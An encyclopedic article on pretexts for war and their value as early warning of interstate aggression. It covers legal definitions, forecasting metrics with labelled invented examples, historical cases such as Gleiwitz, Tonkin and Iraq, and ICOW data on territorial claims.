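# Pretextual justifications for war as an early warning of interstate aggression

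## What counts as a pretext, an aggression and an early warning

Governments that go to war usually give reasons, such as a threat from the neighbouring state, an old claim to its land, or the suffering of their ethnic kin there. These reasons often appear in speeches, official newspapers and diplomatic notes before troops cross a border, and intelligence services have read them for signs of attack since at least the Second World War. Early warning of interstate aggression means using such statements and other signs to estimate the chance that one state will soon attack another.

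How much a foreign minister's claim that a minority across the border is in danger should raise the estimated chance of an invasion depends on how much more often ministers make such claims before invasions than when no invasion follows. If the two frequencies are equal, an analyst learns nothing from the claim, however alarming it sounds. Richards Heuer, in the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* of a CIA book on analytical method, called how well evidence distinguishes between explanations its diagnosticity. A doctor can tell from a high temperature that a patient is ill, but not much about which illness it is. In a made-up exercise on whether Iraq would retaliate for the American bombing of its intelligence headquarters in 1993, Heuer gave Saddam Hussein's public statement no weight, since Saddam might promise revenge and do nothing, or disclaim it and then strike. He did count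 more frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents, because Iraq would be more likely to send them if it were planning an attack. The exercise assumed that the public statement was worthless, though, and only a count of cases can settle whether official statements are so uninformative in real crises.

### Casus belli, pretext and justification rhetoric

A casus belli is an act or event that provokes a war or that a government cites to justify one. Austria-Hungary used the 1914 murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand as its casus belli against Serbia. A pretext is a stated reason for using force that hides or replaces the actual one. A government can use a real event as a pretext or stage one, as Germany did in August 1939 when its agents faked a Polish attack on a radio station at Gleiwitz.

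A stated reason for war is a pretext if it isn't why leaders decided to attack, even if it is true. For example, leaders may say they are invading to protect a minority across the border when they want a port and would have invaded anyway. Their claim is a pretext even if the minority is persecuted. Leaders who attack because they wrongly believe in a threat, and say so, are not using a pretext because they have given their actual reason, though their mistake may be inexcusable.

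In practice, a pretext is hard to tell from an honest mistake. On 4 August 1964 American officials reported that North Vietnamese boats had attacked the destroyer *Maddox* in the Gulf of Tonkin, and Congress then authorised force in Vietnam. No attack took place that day. Many historians regard the incident as a manufactured pretext. Robert McNamara, then defense secretary, later conceded that the attack had not happened but maintained that he and President Johnson had believed it had. The public statements of August 1964 are consistent with either account. Threat inflation, which means presenting a danger as greater or closer than the available evidence supports, falls between an honest mistake and a lie, because officials can exaggerate a danger they half believe in.

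Because motives are so hard to see, it helps to have a term that does not depend on them. Justification rhetoric covers official or officially steered statements that present force against another state as necessary or rightful, whether sincere or not. *A Handbook of Warning Intelligence* (Grabo, 1972), a manual by an analyst at the Pentagon's National Indications Center, similarly uses "propaganda" for everything a state puts out to influence an audience, whether true, false or in between. Justification rhetoric is narrower because it has to make a case for force. The foreign minister's remark about the minority falls just outside the definition because it complains of a wrong without proposing a remedy. If he adds that his country "cannot stand idly by", one of the stock phrases that Grabo associated with past interventions, his statement meets the definition.

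### Aggression, annexation, dispute and war

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids member states to use or threaten force against another state's territory or political independence. They keep the right to defend themselves, and the Security Council may authorise force. Under Article 39, the Council also determines whether an act of aggression has occurred.

Article 1 of the UN General Assembly's *Definition of Aggression* (1974) defines aggression as one state's use of armed force against another's sovereignty, territory or political independence, or in any other way that conflicts with the UN Charter. The examples in Article 3 include invasion, any military occupation that results from it, annexation by force, bombardment, blockade and the sending of armed bands. The state that first uses force in breach of the Charter is presumed to be the aggressor. Under Article 5, "no consideration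 of whatever nature" can justify aggression. A government that invades without a lawful ground therefore commits aggression even if it honestly fears for its kin abroad.

Two other articles leave some room for argument. Article 6 preserves the uses of force that the Charter allows, and Article 7 preserves the right of peoples under colonial, racist or other alien domination to struggle for self-determination and to receive support. A government that wants to look lawful therefore has to describe its attack as something other than aggression, such as self-defence or help for an oppressed people. War Room (2026), the online journal of the US Army War College, points to Russia's legal justifications over Ukraine as a sign that the ban is still the common standard for judging states, despite weak enforcement.

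The legal definition of aggression is nearly useless for counting cases. The United Nations took four special committees and more than two decades to agree on it, and the international lawyer Elizabeth Wilmshurst writes in *Definition of Aggression* that the Security Council has scarcely ever used it for its intended purpose. She also notes that the drafters borrowed from Article 2(4) of the UN Charter but left out threats. Since any of the five permanent members can veto a Council decision, a forecaster who counted only official findings of aggression would have almost no events to predict.

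Political scientists instead classify conflicts by force and deaths. Many use the Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)*, which covers 1816 to 2014. A militarized interstate dispute is a case in which one state explicitly threatens, displays or uses force, short of war, against another state's government, representatives, forces, property or territory. For an interstate war, Sarkees's *The COW Typology of War* requires sustained combat between the regular forces of states and at least 1,000 battle-related deaths. The project later specified that these deaths must occur within twelve months. A state counts as a participant if it loses 100 troops or commits 1,000 to active combat.

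These thresholds don't match the legal categories. Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 was an annexation by force, but it killed very few people and, taken by itself, fell far below the threshold for an interstate war. Forecasts of war therefore leave out such cases, while forecasts of disputes have to count them alongside every naval show of force.

An explicit threat of force is enough to count as a dispute, so a minister's threat can be both the warning sign and the event it is meant to predict. A model that predicts disputes from threatening speeches may therefore partly be predicting the speeches themselves. Gibler and Miller (2023) list individual events back to 1816 and classify each as a threat, a display or a use of force, so a researcher can keep only the uses of force. The Correlates of War incident records go back only to 1993. The Correlates of War Project's data sets on interstate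 war stop in 2007 and those on disputes stop in 2014, so neither covers the Russian invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

### What a usable forecast states

A forecast must specify who will attack whom, by what act, by when, and with what probability if people are to act on it or check it afterwards. An American estimate of March 1951 shows the problem with leaving out the probability.

Stalin expelled Yugoslavia from the Cominform, the Moscow-led association of Communist parties, in June 1948. Soviet propaganda immediately began to denounce Tito's government as a "spy group" in American pay, according to *Dodging Armageddon*, a history in the US National Security Agency's journal. Three years later, American intelligence judged that the extent of the Soviet satellites' "military and propaganda preparations" made an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 a "serious possibility". The estimate specified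 the target, the act and the year, but not the odds. Kent, who had helped to write it, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the planner had assumed they were much lower. Kent then asked his colleagues on the board that had approved the wording, and their answers ranged from 20 percent to 80 percent.

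No attack came in 1951, but that does not show which of them was right. Events that a good forecaster gives a 20 percent chance still happen about one time in five, so only a series of numerical forecasts can show whether the percentages are accurate. Kent proposed a fixed scale on which "probable" meant roughly 75 percent and "probably not" roughly 30 percent. He saw that a 30 percent chance of something grave is highly significant, but that a reader who meets the word "improbable" is likely to stop worrying, which matters a good deal when the event is an invasion.

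### Measuring how good a warning is

The invented counts below describe 1,000 cases, each covering one state's conduct toward another over a year. An analyst flags a case when justification rhetoric appears at the start of the year, then waits to see whether an attack follows.

| | Attack | No attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhetoric flagged | 8 | 198 | 206 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 792 | 794 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

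The base rate is the share of all cases in which an attack occurs, here 10 of 1,000, or 1 percent. Recall is the share of real attacks that the analyst flagged, here 8 of 10, or 80 percent. Precision is the share of flags followed by an attack, here 8 of 206, or just under 4 percent. Precision is this low mainly because attacks are rare. Accuracy, the share of all cases called correctly, is a poor guide for the same reason. The analyst gets 800 of the 1,000 cases right, while someone who never predicted an attack would get 990 right.

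The table also answers the opening question, at least for this imaginary world. Flagged rhetoric appears before 80 percent of the attacks and in 20 percent of the quiet cases, a ratio of 4. By Bayes' rule, the odds of an attack after the statement equal the odds before it multiplied by that ratio:

odds after = (1 to 99) × 4 = 4 to 99, or about 3.9 percent.

The statement quadruples the odds of an invasion, but an invasion is still very unlikely. If the same rhetoric had appeared in 80 percent of the cases without an invasion, the likelihood ratio would have been 1 and the estimate would have stayed at 1 percent.

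The starting figure needs as much care as the ratio, because it depends on which cases the analyst watches. The base rate is tiny across all pairs of states and larger among neighbours with an open quarrel over land. It also depends on recent history. *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval* (Okamoto, Yoshimoto and colleagues, 2023) pooled disputes and wars and measured 2,369 intervals between the end of one conflict and the start of the next between the same two states. From about 250 days to about 55 years, the intervals fit a power law, a distribution with many short values and a few extremely long ones. On that pattern, two states that clashed two years ago are far more likely to clash in the coming year than two that have been at peace for thirty years.

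Many models give each case a score instead of a yes or no. Researchers often report the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random case that ended in attack above a random case that did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The flag in the table has an AUC of 0.80, if ties count as half, even though its precision is only 4 percent. AUC takes no account of the base rate, so it measures how well a model ranks cases but not how many false alarms its users would get.

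Lead time is the interval between a warning and the event it warns of, so it depends on which event is chosen. Grabo recounts that Communist propaganda swung to all-out support for North Korea in the first week of November 1950, and that the American warning committee inferred that China would try to turn the war, almost three weeks before the great Chinese offensive. This was a useful warning of the offensive, but it came too late to warn of Chinese intervention, because Chinese troops had entered Korea in October. Rhetoric that a government repeats every year creates the opposite problem, because an analyst can always find an earlier statement and count it as a warning given decades ahead.

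### Finding the rhetoric, judging the motive, forecasting the attack

Finding rhetoric that justifies war, judging it to be pretextual, and forecasting an attack from it are three separate tasks, though writers on this subject often treat them as one. Each requires its own evidence, and success at one does not imply success at the others.

Two trained readers can identify the rhetoric by separately labeling the same speeches using a shared definition. If their labels mostly agree, the measurement is reliable. The readers don't need to know whether a minister is lying or what his country's army will do.

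Forecasting requires a record of outcomes, including the cases where nothing happened. Grabo drew her stock phrases from long experience of Communist states with controlled media, and she acknowledged exceptions such as the Soviet missile threats during the Suez crisis of 1956. But her discussion does not count the times when officials used the phrases and nothing followed. Without that count, nobody can calculate the precision of the phrases or the ratio by which they should change an estimate, and there is no particular reason to expect the same figures in a country with a free press.

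A forecaster can learn a lot from a statement without settling whether it is honest. In 1965 and 1966, North Vietnam's leaders urged their people to enlist, work longer hours and make sacrifices. According to Grabo, some American analysts dismissed the campaign as "mere propaganda", though it was the best available sign that Hanoi was preparing to send large forces south. Their distrust was reasonable, since Hanoi falsely denied having troops in South Vietnam, but it led them to discard good evidence. Lies can also be good evidence if governments tell a certain kind of lie mostly when they are about to attack.

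A pretext is the hardest of the three to identify, because the wording of a statement doesn't reveal the motive behind it. An official who fears for a minority and an official who wants a port can give the same speech. A lack of evidence of deceit also proves little, since, as Heuer warned in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a well-planned deception should leave little evidence. The analyst has to find out how the minority lives, what the leaders said to each other in private, and when they made the decision. The timing can be especially informative, because if the order to prepare an invasion came before the incident that the government cites as its cause, the incident did not produce the decision. Intelligence services may learn such things in time to use them, while historians usually wait decades for the archives.

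The judgment is still worth attempting because it bears on what might prevent the war. If the leaders truly care about the minority, better protection for it, confirmed by outside observers, could remove their reason to attack. If they want the port, the same concession won't satisfy them, and they will probably find another grievance.

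## How and why governments build a case for war before they start one

Leaders who want a neighbour's port but doubt that their citizens would die for it need another reason to attack. *Between Peace and War* (1981), by the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow, describes "justification of hostility" crises, in which a government has decided on war before the crisis begins and uses the crisis to make the decision acceptable. The book distinguishes these from brinkmanship, in which a government threatens war in the hope that the other side will back down, and from "spinoff" crises, in which a war with one state causes a confrontation with another. For example, a German submarine's sinking of the *Lusitania* in 1915 led to a dispute between Germany and the United States.

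A government that wants to justify a war it has already chosen usually goes through the same steps:

1. It uses a provocation to rouse public opinion.
2. It makes demands that the other state cannot accept.
3. It defends those demands by appealing to principles that most states recognise.
4. It denies or plays down its real aims.
5. It cites the refusal of its demands as the casus belli.

A government engaged in brinkmanship can stop when the other side makes a concession, because it has what it wanted. But if a government has already chosen war and is trying to justify it, a concession takes away its excuse, so it has to find fault with the concession or think of a new demand.

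In *Pretexts for War and the Preinvasion Crisis in Ukraine*, a study for the US Army War College, Gurantz (2024) accepts this account but thinks Lebow exaggerated by making justification a separate type of crisis. Gurantz argues that governments try to justify themselves in every crisis and may invent pretexts even when they would rather not fight. In October 1962, for example, President Kennedy went on television to make the case for a naval blockade of Cuba, and no war followed. If Gurantz is right, analysts can't infer that a government has decided to attack just because it is trying to justify itself. Lebow's category doesn't help them much either, because it depends on when leaders decided to attack, and outsiders seldom know that in time.

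### Whom the government has to persuade

Leaders usually need several groups to cooperate. A legislature may have to vote for war or fund it, soldiers have to be willing to fight, and the public has to bear the losses. *Casualty Sensitivity in Wartime* reviews research finding that Americans accept a war's human costs if they think its cause is just, though they also care about whether they will win. Gurantz adds allied governments, neutral states and even the enemy's population as possible audiences. These foreign audiences help explain why he finds that regimes of every type look for pretexts, since a dictator who controls every newspaper at home may still want to influence opinion abroad.

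A government that depends on an ally may accept a military disadvantage to avoid looking like the aggressor. In 1973 the United States told Israel that it would get no American support if it attacked first. Israel's leaders knew that an Egyptian attack was imminent, but they decided against a pre-emptive strike and against full mobilisation.

Neutral states pose a different problem for an aggressor, who wants them to stay out. Che, Huang and Lim (2026), in *First They Came for the Others*, modelled an attacker who may want to conquer one neighbour or two. The second neighbour sees the attack on the first and has to guess whether it will be next. Two victims who fight together do better than if they surrender, but a victim who fights alone does worse, so the first gives in if it expects no help. The second joins the fight only if it puts the chance of being attacked later above a threshold:

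κ = (p₂ℓ + d) / ℓ

Here ℓ is a victim's loss if conquered, d is its loss from fighting, and p₂ is the chance that the attacker defeats both victims together. If ℓ is 100, d is 20 and p₂ is 40 percent, the threshold is 60 percent. An attacker who lowers the second neighbour's estimate from 70 to 50 percent will therefore keep it out of the war.

An aggressor can divide its victims by claiming a limited grievance. In Che and colleagues' examples, Hitler presented the Sudetenland in 1938 as a limited question about ethnic Germans, and Russia presented Crimea in 2014 as a historical exception. They also find, surprisingly, that a strong norm against aggression can help an aggressor do this. The norm makes attacks less likely, but when one happens, onlookers assume the attacker had an exceptional reason. Suppose every allowed combination of values for the two targets is equally likely, and the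 attacker expects the first victim to surrender. The chance that the second is also a target is then (1 − c)/(1 + c), where c is the cost of an attack as a share of the largest possible gain from one victim. If a stronger norm raises c from 0.2 to 0.5, the chance falls from 67 to 33 percent, and the second neighbour stays out.

This theoretical result suggests that a modest claim to one province is weak evidence that a government will stop there, because a government with larger ambitions has good reason to make the same claim. The result doesn't show how often such claims deceive anyone.

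In *Why Leaders Lie* (2011), Mearsheimer concluded that leaders appear more likely to lie about foreign policy to their own people than to other governments. He had expected to find many lies between governments but had to work hard to find any. He could only study lies that somebody had exposed, but his finding is a reason to analyse speeches to a home audience separately from diplomatic notes.

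### Why an emergency persuades better than an argument

The real reasons for a war are often complicated. As Gurantz points out, leaders weigh short-term and long-term considerations and take calculated risks, and even a defensible calculation may not sound urgent or morally clear. An emergency lets them say that the enemy has made peace impossible and the country has to fight now. After military incidents, leaders typically describe the enemy's attack as unprovoked and part of a larger plan of aggression, whether or not that is true.

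It is still a little puzzling that one incident, possibly a fake one, can change so many minds. One explanation is that frightened people stop thinking carefully. *The Benefit of the Doubt* (Colaresi 2007) argues instead that rallying behind a leader in a crisis can be rational. Leaders who invent an emergency for private reasons risk punishment if someone later finds out. Where exposure and punishment are likely, fewer leaders will take that risk, so citizens have better grounds for believing a leader who announces an emergency.

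Colaresi tested this on the United States by checking whether the size of rallies varied with conditions such as divided government, election years, term limits, freedom of information laws and trust in government. The results strongly supported his model. But citizens can only punish a leader afterward, and a leader who wants a war badly enough may accept the punishment.

Another explanation is that incidents help people to coordinate. Many citizens may support a war only if they expect others to. They might infer what their neighbours think from an attack that everyone hears about on the same day, but not from a long argument about the balance of power. Gurantz notes that such an incident can produce support even if people still doubt some of the details. This explanation is more discouraging for anyone who hopes to stop a war by exposing a lie, because the exposure has to be as public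 as the incident and come before people have taken sides. It has less direct evidence than Colaresi's model, since Gurantz offers it as a possibility based on work about coordination in other settings.

### Threat inflation

Threat inflation is the easiest tactic to see early because governments can exaggerate a danger without waiting for an incident. Gurantz gives the example of the Iraq War, before which the Bush administration misrepresented its intelligence to suggest that Saddam Hussein would soon have a nuclear bomb and was working with al-Qaeda.

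The campaign began in late summer 2002. On 26 August Vice President Cheney said there was no doubt that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. President Bush took the case to the United Nations in September, Congress authorised force in October, and Secretary of State Powell presented intelligence to the Security Council in February 2003. Katz (2017), in *When Democracies Choose War*, treats the campaign as the marketing of a "new product", the phrase the White House chief of staff used to explain why the campaign had not started earlier in August.

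A government's campaign for war leaves a large public record, in which officials make their claims with growing certainty and describe the danger as getting closer. They often cite secret evidence as well. In October 1941 President Roosevelt said he had a secret map of Nazi plans for South America. The map was a British forgery, and scholars disagree about whether he knew. Critics found it hard to challenge such claims at the time because they needed independent information, enough credibility to contradict the government and a way to reach the same audience.

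Governments also inflate threats for reasons unrelated to a plan to attack. In the 1960 election campaign, Kennedy accused the Eisenhower administration of letting the Soviet Union get ahead in missiles. The "missile gap" did not exist, and the accusation served to win votes and justify higher military spending. An analyst who reads only the descriptions of the threat could easily mistake a budget campaign for preparation for war.

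### Provoked and staged incidents

*How to Start a War* (Maddox, 2016) defines strategic provocation as the use of deception to bring about violence against one's own state, which lets the leader claim self-defence. In 1870, for example, the Prussian chancellor Bismarck edited a royal message about French demands so that it read as a flat refusal, and Napoleon III declared war.

In 1846 President Polk sent American troops into territory that both the United States and Mexico claimed. Mexican forces attacked one of their patrols in April. In his war message of 11 May, Polk called the attack unprovoked and said that the United States had "tried every effort at reconciliation". According to Gurantz, Polk did not mention that his troops had moved into disputed land, and talks had already collapsed over American demands for Mexican territory. Congress authorised the war, although many members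 had serious doubts.

A false-flag operation is one staged so that someone else appears responsible. Germany carried one out at Gleiwitz on 31 August 1939, when its agents faked a Polish attack and broadcast a message in Polish from the radio station. In Gurantz's account, they also shot a prisoner whom they had dressed in a Polish uniform and showed the body to journalists. Germany invaded Poland the next morning.

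President Johnson used the Gulf of Tonkin reports differently. North Vietnamese boats had clashed with the *Maddox* on 2 August 1964, but the second attack, reported two days later, never happened. A government in this position can make its case for war by treating an ambiguous report as certain, without provoking or faking an attack.

Leaders can also use unrest in another country, or a war between other states, as a pretext for sending in troops. Hitler engineered political crises in Austria and Czechoslovakia and then claimed that German troops had to protect civilians and restore order. The Soviet Union repeatedly said that governments in Eastern Europe had invited its forces. In 1956 Britain and France secretly arranged for Israel to attack Egypt, and then demanded that both sides withdraw from the Suez Canal so that British and French troops could separate them.

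Staged incidents give the shortest warning because planners keep them secret and want to use them while the shock is fresh. Analysts can see troops moving towards a disputed border earlier, but they also see many patrols that lead to nothing. Incidents also don't force anyone to fight. CNAS (2024), an American think tank, notes that the United States did not retaliate when Soviet troops shot down an American spy plane over Cuba in 1962. Analysts can learn more from the decision to publicise an incident and demand a military response than from the incident itself.

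### Counterfeit diplomacy

In counterfeit diplomacy, a government negotiates so that it can blame the other side when the talks fail. On 23 July 1914, almost four weeks after the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, Austria-Hungary gave Serbia a list of ten demands and 48 hours to answer. Gurantz describes the demands as almost impossible to meet and says Serbia surprised everyone by accepting nine. Austria-Hungary still declared war on 28 July.

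Austria-Hungary had a real grievance. As the Washington Free Beacon's *War and Responsibility* notes, agents of a foreign military had taken part in killing the heir to its throne. But Lebow writes that most statesmen did not fear for the peace of Europe until they learned the terms of Austria-Hungary's ultimatum to Serbia. They were right to treat the terms as more informative than the murder, but the ultimatum came only five days before Austria-Hungary declared war.

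In the cases studied by the political scientist Evan Braden Montgomery, who coined the term "counterfeit diplomacy", governments usually made fairly accommodating offers rather than harsh ultimatums, according to Gurantz's summary. They designed these offers to look reasonable while expecting a refusal, or kept talks going to show that they had tried. Before the Gulf War of 1991, the United States proposed meetings with Iraq even though it did not intend to change its terms.

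The opponent can cause trouble by accepting the offer or making a serious counteroffer. Montgomery was puzzled that opponents so rarely did either. Gurantz suggests that they faced a dilemma, because concessions can be damaging and invite further demands without preventing the war. Even the milder offers usually contained something unacceptable to the opponent.

The American offers in 1990 and 1991 also show that insincere diplomacy does not make a war aggressive. Iraq had invaded Kuwait, and the Security Council had authorised force to drive it out. An analyst has to ask both whether the talks are sincere and who is trying to change the situation by force.

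The table gives rough lead times for the cases above, counted from the public statement or event most closely tied to each tactic.

| Case | Public sign | Use of force | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico, 1846 | Polk's war message, 11 May | First fighting, 25 April | None |
| Serbia, 1914 | Ultimatum, 23 July | Declaration of war, 28 July | 5 days |
| Poland, 1939 | Gleiwitz broadcast, 31 August | Invasion, 1 September | Hours |
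| Vietnam, 1964–65 | Report of second attack, 4 August | Sustained bombing, 2 March | 7 months |
| Iraq, 2002–03 | Cheney's speech, 26 August | Invasion, 20 March | Nearly 7 months |

These lead times depend heavily on which events are counted as the pretext and as the start of the war. Counting the US air strikes on North Vietnam on 5 August 1964 as the start of that war would cut its lead time to a day. The German press had been accusing Poland of atrocities for months before Gleiwitz, so counting those accusations as the pretext would lengthen the lead time for the invasion of Poland. Still, an analyst who waits for a staged incident or a final ultimatum will usually have very little time left.

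### Telling a pretext from a sincere reason

One way to test whether a stated reason is a pretext is to look for a claim the speaker must have known was false. The German government knew that Poland had not attacked Gleiwitz, so its claim of an attack was a lie. This test doesn't work when officials are mistaken, and it misses pretexts that are true. It can also go wrong if the analyst trusts the wrong side. Mearsheimer observes that Saddam Hussein did not lie about whether he had weapons of mass destruction before the Iraq War, but many governments assumed he was lying.

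Another test is whether the government has designed its demands to be refused. A very short deadline and demands that no independent state could accept are both suspicious, and going to war after the other side has accepted almost everything is even more so. But a government engaged in brinkmanship may also demand too much and set a short deadline to frighten its opponent into a deal. And the test would miss most of Montgomery's cases, in which the offers looked reasonable.

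Analysts can also watch whether a government changes its demands when someone answers its complaint. On 7 March 2003 the head of the UN's nuclear inspectors reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. Ten days later Bush gave Saddam Hussein and his sons 48 hours to leave the country, and his spokesman then said American forces would enter Iraq even if they left. The change suggests that the weapons were not the only reason for the war. But Bush may still have believed that Iraq had them and was hiding them from the inspectors. Governments also often have several real reasons for war and stress different ones to different audiences.

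The best evidence that a justification is a pretext is a record that leaders chose war before the event they cite. According to his diary, President Polk told his cabinet on 9 May 1846 that he would ask for war over Mexico's unpaid debts and its refusal to receive his envoy. News of the Mexican attack on a US patrol arrived that evening. On 7 July 1914, nearly all of Austria-Hungary's senior ministers agreed to make demands that Serbia would almost certainly refuse. From April 1939, Hitler's armed forces had orders to be ready to attack Poland at any time from 1 September.

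Such records rarely become public in time to help. The British minutes of July 2002, in which the head of the Secret Intelligence Service reported that Washington now saw military action as inevitable, came out in 2005. Records can also be ambiguous. Johnson's officials drafted a congressional resolution on Vietnam in the spring of 1964, months before the Tonkin reports. The draft shows that they wanted authority to use force and were ready to seize an opportunity, but not that they invented the attack. War plans are ambiguous too, because armed forces plan for many wars that their governments never intend to fight.

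None of these tests works well for leaders who have deceived themselves. Gurantz warns that leaders may sincerely believe claims that look outrageous to outsiders, especially when believing them serves their interests. A government can also lie about an incident while sincerely believing in the danger. According to Churchill, Roosevelt said in 1941 that "everything was to be done to force an 'incident'" with Germany. Roosevelt misrepresented the naval clashes that followed, but he had good reason to think Nazi Germany was dangerous.

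Some historical evidence supports a degree of suspicion about governments' stated reasons for war. In *The Past and Future of War*, Lebow used a data set of wars since 1648 to argue that rising, great and dominant powers have rarely fought mainly for security or material gain. They fought far more often for standing, meaning their rank among other states. Since governments almost never give this as their reason, their claims of self-defence may often be pretexts. But the result depends on judging the motive for each war, the same difficult task an analyst faces in a new crisis.

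### What a forecaster should expect

If governments build a case because they need support, their rhetoric should be most visible when they have to win over a legislature, an electorate or allies, and when they can delay an attack. It should be harder to see when they depend on surprise. Lebow's steps imply that a government may complain loudly about its neighbour while insisting that it has no plans to attack, so such denials should offer little reassurance.

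Forecasters are unlikely to see a formal declaration of war before the fighting starts. Maddox cites a nineteenth-century British officer's study of 107 wars between 1700 and 1870. Governments declared war before the violence began in fewer than ten of them. A government can still spend months making its case for war without declaring it, as the United States did over Iraq.

Gurantz points out that governments justify themselves in every crisis, which makes their justifications a weak warning of war. Suppose, using invented figures, that one crisis in ten leads to war, and that justification rhetoric appears in 90 percent of the crises that do and in 70 percent of those that don't. Hearing the rhetoric would then raise a forecaster's estimate of the chance of war only from 10 to 12.5 percent. Suppose also that governments reject a reply accepting nearly all their demands in 40 percent of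 the crises that lead to war and in 5 percent of the others. Seeing such a rejection would raise the estimate from 10 to about 47 percent. If the real figures were anything like these, forecasters would learn much more from how a government responds to concessions than from its justifications.

A serious objection is that governments have started many wars on very thin excuses. Nafziger (2014) argues in *Going to War* that long-running tensions and disputes often matter most and can make the official cause look trivial. Hitler told his commanders on 22 August 1939 that he would supply a propaganda reason for the war and that it did not matter whether anyone believed it. If a flimsy story is enough, the quality of a government's case is a poor guide to whether it will attack.

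Some leaders have given up military advantages because they lacked a justification for war. Israel did so in 1973, and Gurantz writes that even Hitler delayed his invasion of Czechoslovakia after the Munich agreement took away his excuse. But Hitler occupied the rest of the Czech lands less than six months later.

Forecasting depends less on whether pretexts win support than on whether leaders think they do. Leaders who overestimate the value of a pretext will still make speeches and issue ultimatums that an analyst can read. Leaders who think almost any excuse will do are harder to forecast, because they can wait until the night before the attack to offer one.

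## How often claims to land, kin and security are followed by force

Between 1816 and 2001, governments made 843 recorded claims to land that another state held. More than 70% of these claims never led to a military dispute in which anyone died. Such counts include the cases missing from Grabo's list of stock phrases, in which a government stated a grievance but did not attack. Researchers have counted claims to land thoroughly and have more recently begun to count claims about ethnic kin, but they have much less data on claims of self-defence.

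### Claims to land

The 843 claims come from the Issue Correlates of War (ICOW) project, which has collected data since the late 1990s on the issues that states quarrel over. In *The Issue Correlates of War Territorial Claims Data, 1816-2001*, Frederick, Hensel and Macaulay count a claim only when someone with authority over foreign policy, such as a president or foreign minister, demands sovereignty over a specific piece of territory that another state also claims. They exclude speeches by legislators or soldiers unless the government backs them, and vague demands for living space or a route to the sea. Leaders who want a neighbour's port therefore aren't counted as making a territorial claim until they name the port. The project also leaves out complaints about the treatment of minorities, which it records separately.

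ICOW calls the state that wants the land the challenger and the state that holds it the target. A claim lasts until the challenger's government stops making it, even if people in the territory keep up the demand. To see how often force followed, the researchers looked up every militarized interstate dispute between the two states while the claim was open and checked whether it was about the claim.

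At least one such dispute arose over 353 of the claims (42 percent), and disputes with deaths arose over 232 (28 percent). A single death is enough for a dispute to count as deadly, so even the smaller figure includes many events far short of an invasion.

The researchers also scored how much each territory mattered. Each side gets one point for each of six features, for a maximum of 12: natural resources, a strategic location, a permanent population, status as homeland rather than a colony, ties of ethnicity, language or religion with the inhabitants, and rule over the territory within the past two centuries.

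| Importance score | Claims | Any militarized dispute | Dispute with deaths | No militarized dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (8–12) | 402 | 53% | 40% | 47% |
| Moderate (5–7) | 356 | 35% | 19% | 65% |
| Low (1–4) | 85 | 18% | 7% | 82% |
| All claims | 843 | 42% | 28% | 58% |

A low score is more informative than a high one. High scores went to 69 percent of the claims that led to deaths and 40 percent of those that did not, so a high score multiplies the odds of deaths by only about 1.7. A low score divides the odds by about five, but only a tenth of claims score that low. The researchers assigned the scores with hindsight, and an analyst at the time might have rated some territories differently.

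These rates cover the whole life of a claim, which is often very long. *The ICOW Territorial Claims Data Set* gives figures for 191 claims in the Americas and Western Europe, which were open for a combined 6,052 years. Those claims led to 205 militarized disputes, or about one for every 30 years a claim was open. They also led to 1,004 attempts at a peaceful settlement, almost five for each militarized dispute.

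Claims averaged more than one dispute each, but only a little over 40 percent of claims in the Americas and in Europe ever had one, so a minority of claims had repeated disputes. This fits Okamoto and colleagues' finding that two states are much more likely to clash if they have clashed recently. It suggests that analysts should consider the last fight over a territory as well as the latest speech about it.

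By 2001, 736 of the claims had ended. The two governments settled about a third by negotiation, and challengers dropped or renounced another 16 percent. Conquest appears to account for 9 percent, but the figure rises to 25 percent when Frederick and colleagues count as conquests the many treaties they say merely confirmed what armies had already decided.

A forecaster also has to consider the many pairs of states that have no claim against each other. *Claimability in International Relations* (Kikuta 2026) covers pairs of states with a realistic chance of fighting between 1946 and 2001. Only 1.6 percent of its observations included a military conflict, which could be a threat or show of force as well as combat. Among the peaceful observations, 4 percent had a dispute on ICOW's lists. Out of every 1,000 observations, about 16 had a conflict and about 39 had a dispute but no conflict. Even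 if all 16 conflicts involved a listed dispute, an analyst who raised the alarm over every dispute would have been right in 16 cases out of 55, or 29 percent. The share involving an actual attack would be lower.

The same numbers are also a reason to watch claims. A dispute appears in only 4 percent of cases without a conflict, so its presence could multiply the odds of one by as much as 25. The true figure is lower if some conflicts began without a recorded claim, but a list of claims still identifies the few pairs of states that have something to fight over.

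### Which claims to land turn violent

In *The die is cast?*, Watanabe and Enterline (2025) studied 209 territorial claims in Asia and Oceania from 1816 to 2001. They found that military escalation was significantly more likely when a claim grew out of an invasion, the loss of land in an earlier conflict, or a new state's independence than when it was "pristine", meaning that a government first raised it through diplomacy without earlier fighting. In ICOW's data, 48 percent of claims in Asia and Oceania led to a militarized dispute, the highest share of any region, and the region had 51 of the world's 107 open claims at the end of 2001.

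The result for invasions is less useful for early warning than it may seem. If a government invades first and claims the land afterwards, the claim can only help predict further fighting. Claims to land lost in an earlier conflict are more useful, because outsiders know about the loss and it may come years before any attempt to take the land back. Forecasters can list such losses without judging how angry a speech sounds.

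The government in power matters too. In *Nationalist political elites and territorial disputes*, Kwon and Kim analysed territorial claims from 1901 to 2001 and found that nationalist governing elites were more likely to start territorial disputes and less likely to seek peaceful solutions, especially over land with symbolic value. In at least some of their tests, though, a dispute starts when a government makes a claim. Those tests help explain who will demand land, which happens earlier and much more often than an attack.

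Since the Second World War, new claims have also shifted from territory with natural resources or strategic value towards territory that both sides regard as homeland. Frederick and colleagues attribute this partly to decolonisation. They also suggest that taking land for material gain may have become less acceptable under international norms, while the wishes of the people who live there still matter. If they are right, a government that wants an oil field has good reason to base its claim on history or kinship.

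### Claims on behalf of kin

A foreign minister who says that a minority across the border is in danger has not made a territorial claim, but he makes an identity claim if he demands that the neighbouring government act. The ICOW Project's *The ICOW Identity Claims Data Set* requires an explicit demand about the group's treatment or status from an official who can speak for the government on foreign policy.

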